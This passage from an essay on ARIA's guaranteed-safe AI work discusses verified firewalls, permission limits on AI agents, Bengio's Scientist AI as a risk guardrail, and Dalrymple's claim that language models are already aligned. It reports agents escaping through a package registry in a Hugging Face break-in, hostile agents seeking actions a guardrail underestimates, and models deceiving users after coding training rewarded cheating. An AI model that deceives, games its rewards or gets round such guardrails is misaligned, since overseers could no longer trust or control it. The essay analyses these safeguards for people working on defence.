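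The proof covers every possible message, but it assumes that the encryption and the underlying operating system are correct. ARIA wants later proofs to extend through the compiled program to the processor, because an attacker can still attack any layer that nobody has verified.

| Attack | Does the proof stop it? |
|---|---|
| A malformed message that exploits a bug in the gateway | Yes |
| A forged or altered command from someone without the keys | Yes, if the encryption is sound |
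| An old command, recorded and sent again | Yes, if the specification forbids it |
| A trick that gets an employee to hand over a login | No |
| Access through a setting that someone got wrong | No, unless the proof covers the settings too |
| Hardware that someone tampered with before delivery | No |
| A harmful command from a hijacked computer in the control room | No, because the command is authentic |
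| A flood of traffic that blocks the connection | No |

ARIA calls the attacks that such proofs can address "pure cyber", and estimates that they account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of all cyberattacks. It also cites a European Commission estimate that the annual cost of cybercrime doubled between 2015 and 2020. If verified software immediately stopped every pure cyber attack, but the cost of the others kept doubling every five years, the total would return to its old level in 2.6 to 3.7 years. It would probably return sooner, because attackers would switch to the kinds of attack that still worked, and AI would help them.

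The other limit is the labor that proofs require. The best-known verified operating-system kernel, seL4, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that rate, a program of 100,000 lines would take about 290 person-years. ARIA is betting that AI can do most of this work, a reasonable bet given the recent results on proofs about real programs.

Some verified components have already been built without needing a rival to slow down. *Protocols to Code* (2024) describes the first formally verified internet router, with proofs covering both its security protocol and the code that runs it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has proved that one component of its servers keeps customers' virtual machines isolated from each other. That component became generally available in June 2026, according to InfoQ (2026).

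### Verified limits on AI agents

The ARIA call also includes two small systems related to the gatekeeper. One forces everything an AI model produces, including its requests to use other software, through a fixed series of checks. The proof would show that no output can bypass the checks, but not that the checks give good results. The other gives each AI agent a set of permissions that it cannot forge. Its designers assume that someone may hijack the agent, and they prove only that the agent can't exceed those permissions.

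A verified permission system might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. It could have enforced exactly the permissions that OpenAI's engineers chose and still let the agents out through the package registry.

Bengio's proposed *Scientist AI* could provide one of the checks. It would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. A developer could use it to screen a less trusted agent's actions. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that each proposed action would cause serious harm, and the system would block the action if that probability was above a set limit.

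Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions Bengio's proposal as a possible aid to world modelling. AI would extract competing hypotheses from the scientific literature and reason over them with approximate probabilities. This could be ready as a guardrail before people have written and audited a complete world model, but it would estimate the risk rather than prove a limit on it.

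The developer would also have to add up the risks of individual actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the guardrail allows each one a risk of serious harm of up to one in a million. If every action carried the maximum risk, the chance of serious harm would be about 1 per cent per day and 97 per cent over a year. The guardrail therefore has to judge whole plans as well as single steps. A hostile agent would also look for actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates. Soares raises a similar objection to davidad's theorem.

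The two ideas fit together well. A verified series of checks would stop the agent from bypassing the Scientist AI, but would not prove that the Scientist AI's judgement is good. Neither safeguard would restrain an agent that another company runs without them.

### Guarantees in narrow fields

An operator can also use guaranteed-safe AI in its own field, as the utility does with its power grid, regardless of what AI companies do elsewhere. HASH, for example, leads an ARIA project on the supply of medicines. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the main processes, and is now testing uses of AI with industrial partners. But the cancelled funding round would have taken this kind of project further.

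Operators can make the proof easier by shortening the period it covers. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests approving an AI system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. In the power-grid example, the world model had about a 0.9 per cent chance of being wrong over a year, but the chance over a day is 0.0024 per cent. Renewing the approval daily doesn't reduce the yearly risk unless operators use the time between approvals to find and correct errors in the model.

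Ammann's most ambitious example is a "civilisational immune system" against engineered viruses. Software would first flag DNA sequences whose proteins might help a virus enter human cells. Scientists would then develop an antibody against each of those proteins, and DNA synthesisers would be blocked from making any sequence for which no antibody worked. Hospitals would be able to produce the antibodies on site, and a monitoring network would check the environment for the flagged sequences. Ammann accepts that this is beyond current capabilities. The block on synthesisers could be introduced first, but a synthesiser without it could still make the virus.

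Ammann expects narrow applications to make it harder for rogue people or AI systems to cause large-scale havoc, so that society can still manage the arrival of more powerful AI. That is a reason to build these applications even if no slowdown comes, but someone still has to find a way to manage the more powerful AI.

### Dalrymple's hope for language models

Dalrymple has gone further than ARIA. By early 2026 he believed that some language models were already aligned enough to help people defend against the dangerous ones. In *Dialogue*, he debated this with Gabriel Alfour, who works on projects to slow AI down. Dalrymple thinks language models "grokked the natural abstraction of what it means to be Good" somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He means that they came to understand goodness itself instead of just imitating people's values, and that very different minds would arrive at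 the same concept.

He used to see AlphaZero, an AI that mastered board games without learning anything about morality, as strong evidence that an AI can be a brilliant strategist with no moral sense. He still thinks this is possible, but he now believes the most efficient way to make an AI good at strategy involves teaching it nearly every human concept, including moral ones.

In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a discussion with Vals, Dalrymple (davidad) says the models are probably "in the right basin", like a ball on the side of a bowl that will roll to the bottom if nobody interferes. He doesn't think they are flawless, and he puts the remaining risk at 5 to 8 per cent, which he calls unacceptable. But he expects self-improving AI to become more moral as well as more capable.

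This reverses his earlier case for waiting. He thinks a pause would have been better in 2023. Since then, he argues, openly available AI has come close to being very dangerous in hacking, biology and manipulating people's beliefs. A pause now would leave attackers with that AI and delay the better AI that could protect people from it. He calls the present "an exceptionally dangerous place to pause progress". He also sees little hope in international agreements.

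His plan still includes verification. He wants aligned AI to rewrite all critical software with proofs. He would trust the models to mean well but not to avoid mistakes, and he told Alfour that nobody should use these models in critical systems without formal verification.

His evidence is hard for others to check. In *Dialogue*, he says his confidence returned "as a result of talking to LLMs about it", and accepts that this will make some people very suspicious. He doesn't think existing benchmarks capture the quality he means, but believes someone with more than a thousand hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours.

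*Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* argues that either Dalrymple is right and the technical problem of alignment is basically solved, or the models have fooled someone who understands the dangers of AI better than almost anyone. Commenters suggested milder explanations, including that Dalrymple is overconfident or that the models behave well only because alignment researchers keep working on them. Another commenter doubted that today's good behaviour would survive a fundamental change in how AI works. Vendrov doesn't expect conclusive evidence either way, so he thinks alignment research has to continue.

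Alfour objected that Claude Opus still deceived him, in conversation and when writing code. He also thought that talking sensibly about morality is poor evidence of how anyone would use power, since most people would use great power badly. Dalrymple agreed that models often try to deceive their users. He blamed their coding training, which has rewarded cheating, and expected the deception to fade as AI systems took over more of their own improvement. The obvious way to test that prediction is to let AI improve itself, which his critics want to prevent.

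Vals raised the most important objection for policy, arguing that a pause would reduce the risk from AI under many theories of how AI works, while Dalrymple's course is good only if his own theory is right. Dalrymple's answer depends on freely available models already being dangerous. Vals thought many people would dispute that, because training runs still cost so much.

Some evidence supports Dalrymple on hacking. ARIA reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, although Anthropic controls access to that model. ARIA has not adopted his optimism as its policy. Verified software is worth building whether or not he is right, but the case against a pause depends on his optimism being correct.

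### Which fallbacks replace the original aim

The original aim was to end the acute risk period. The dates in this table are rough judgements, except for the end date of ARIA's project.

| Fallback | Threat addressed | Threat left open | Who must act | How soon it could help | Replaces the aim, or buys time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified firewall and similar software | Remote attacks through software bugs | Stolen logins, wrong settings, hijacked insiders | Software makers and infrastructure operators | Some components now; ARIA's by late 2027, then years of installation | Buys time |
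| Verified limits on AI agents | An agent that exceeds its permissions | Permissions that allow too much; agents without limits | Companies that run agents | About 2028, if a team takes it on | Buys time |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Actions with a high estimated risk | Wrong estimates; agents without a guardrail | AI developers | Unknown | Buys time |
| Guaranteed-safe AI in narrow fields | Accidents caused by AI in that field | Everything outside the field | Operators and regulators | Several years | Achieves the aim only within the field |
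| Defences against engineered viruses | Dangerous DNA and outbreaks | Synthesisers outside the scheme; other weapons | Synthesiser makers and health services | Screening first; the full system needs better science | Buys time |
| Working with AI that seems aligned | Attackers and hostile AI | A mistaken judgement about the AI | AI companies and the people who oversee them | Now | Replaces it, if Dalrymple is right |

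A verified firewall might delay the first disastrous attack on a power grid by a few years. That delay would be very valuable if researchers used it to improve their world models and diplomats tried again to negotiate a slowdown. But AI would keep advancing, so defenders would have to extend their proofs to new software just to maintain the same protection. Under a real slowdown, that work would get easier each year instead of harder.

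Dalrymple's fallback is the only one that tries to deal with superintelligence built by a careless rival. People who reject his view of language models therefore have no substitute for a slowdown among these fallbacks, and should keep trying to get a slowdown while they build the defences.

### If the slowdown comes late

A slowdown may still come after an accident. Vendrov expects an AI system to cause hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage within the next couple of years, without threatening humanity's survival. He predicts that the American public would then demand at least some kind of halt, and that a government official inside each major laboratory would have to approve new models. He doubts that military work would stop.

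Governments would design such a halt within weeks, and it might cover only the United States and its allies. Researchers working on guaranteed-safe AI would be much better placed if they already had a list of projects for the halt, a draft standard for ending it, and an estimate of the computing power they would need. Verified software and partial world models would be useful from the first day. The halt would set back Dalrymple's approach most, because it relies on AI continuing to improve itself.
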